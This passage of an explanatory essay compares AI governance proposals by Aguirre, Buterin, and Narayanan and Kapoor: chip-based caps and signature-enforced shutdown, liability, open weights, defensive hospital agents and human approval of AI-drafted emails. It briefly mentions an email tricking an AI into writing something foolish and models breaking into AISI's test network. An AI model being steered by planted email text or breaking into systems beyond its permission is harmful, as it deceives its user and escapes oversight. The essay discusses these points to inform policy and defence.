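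### Measures that serve both

Aguirre and Buterin both support liability, which makes a closely supervised system cheaper to insure than one run recklessly. Their proposals could also share much of the hardware. A chip that proves what it has been computing would help inspectors enforce a permanent cap, and a secure component on the same chip could require Buterin's weekly signatures to keep running. Governments could therefore order the chips before deciding which policy to adopt. They would still have to decide who holds the signing keys, because that body could shut down a competitor's data centre as easily as a dangerous one.

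Specialised defensive tools raise fewer problems. One program might write proofs that a hospital's software is secure, and another might look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage. Aguirre would regulate such programs lightly because each does a single job, and Buterin would want people to fund them because they make attacks harder.

Buterin's personal set-up shows that general AI can sometimes satisfy both camps too. In April 2026 he described how his AI can draft messages to other people but cannot send them without his approval. If a stranger's email tricks the AI into writing something foolish, Buterin can catch the mistake before the reply is sent. The approval step protects him from attackers and keeps the AI a tool when it sends messages, which is the action most likely to affect others. This works for one careful person who reads what he approves, but an office that sent 5,000 messages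 a day would soon be approving them without reading them.

### Where they conflict

The proposals conflict most clearly over open weights, since a model cannot be both freely available and restricted to approved users. Their conflict over defensive agents may be harder to avoid, because it arises even inside a single hospital.

Suppose an intruder needs 20 minutes to get from one hacked computer to the patients' records, and the engineer on call needs 40 minutes to respond. If the defending agent has to wait for the engineer's approval, it will act too late. The hospital could let the agent take steps that staff can easily undo, such as disconnecting a computer, and require approval for lasting changes to software. If the agent raised 100 false alarms a year and each cost £500 in lost work, the hospital would lose £50,000 a year in exchange for protection against an attack that might cost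 it millions. It would also have to exempt computers that keep patients alive and watch for attackers who set off false alarms on purpose.

Aguirre could probably accept an agent that only disconnects computers. An agent that hunts for unknown flaws would be harder for him to accept, because it needs much the same skills and freedom as a hacker. The models that broke into AISI's test network would be valuable to a defender for this reason. If governments forbid such agents, criminals with stolen or open models will have them while hospitals don't. An exemption for defenders would keep the dangerous combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence in use, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender.

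One compromise is to let a few closely supervised teams run the strongest agents and send the repairs to everyone else. Tool AI advocates would have fewer agents to worry about, but hospitals would depend on those teams, and Buterin wants to avoid that kind of dependence on a central protector.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine parts of both proposals in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but without the caps. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they deny that this requires drastic policies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from it because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous,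 and they expect supervising it to become a growing share of human work.

They would keep control of AI with familiar engineering methods, such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. To prevent misuse, they favour defences outside the model, which is close to d/acc. For example, an AI writing a persuasive email often cannot tell whether the sender is a legitimate business or a scammer, so they would rather strengthen the filters that catch fraudulent messages. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because such rules are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few systems with the same flaws.

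The evidence from ordinary work supports them. Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and Naam's comparison suggests that models can succeed in tests years before they are reliable in use. Their argument is weakest for AI companies, which can use their own models on the day training finishes, whereas a hospital may need years to adopt a new system. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI research could change completely in 2027 while most workplaces look much as they do now.

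Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend measures that would help no matter who is right, including early-warning systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Aguirre and Buterin could support all of these. A register of advanced chips is harder to agree on. It would be much less of a burden than a cap, and a government could not create one quickly in an emergency, so there is a good case for starting one before anyone knows whether caps are necessary. Anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of drastic measures could reply that officials who have a register will be tempted to use it for such measures.
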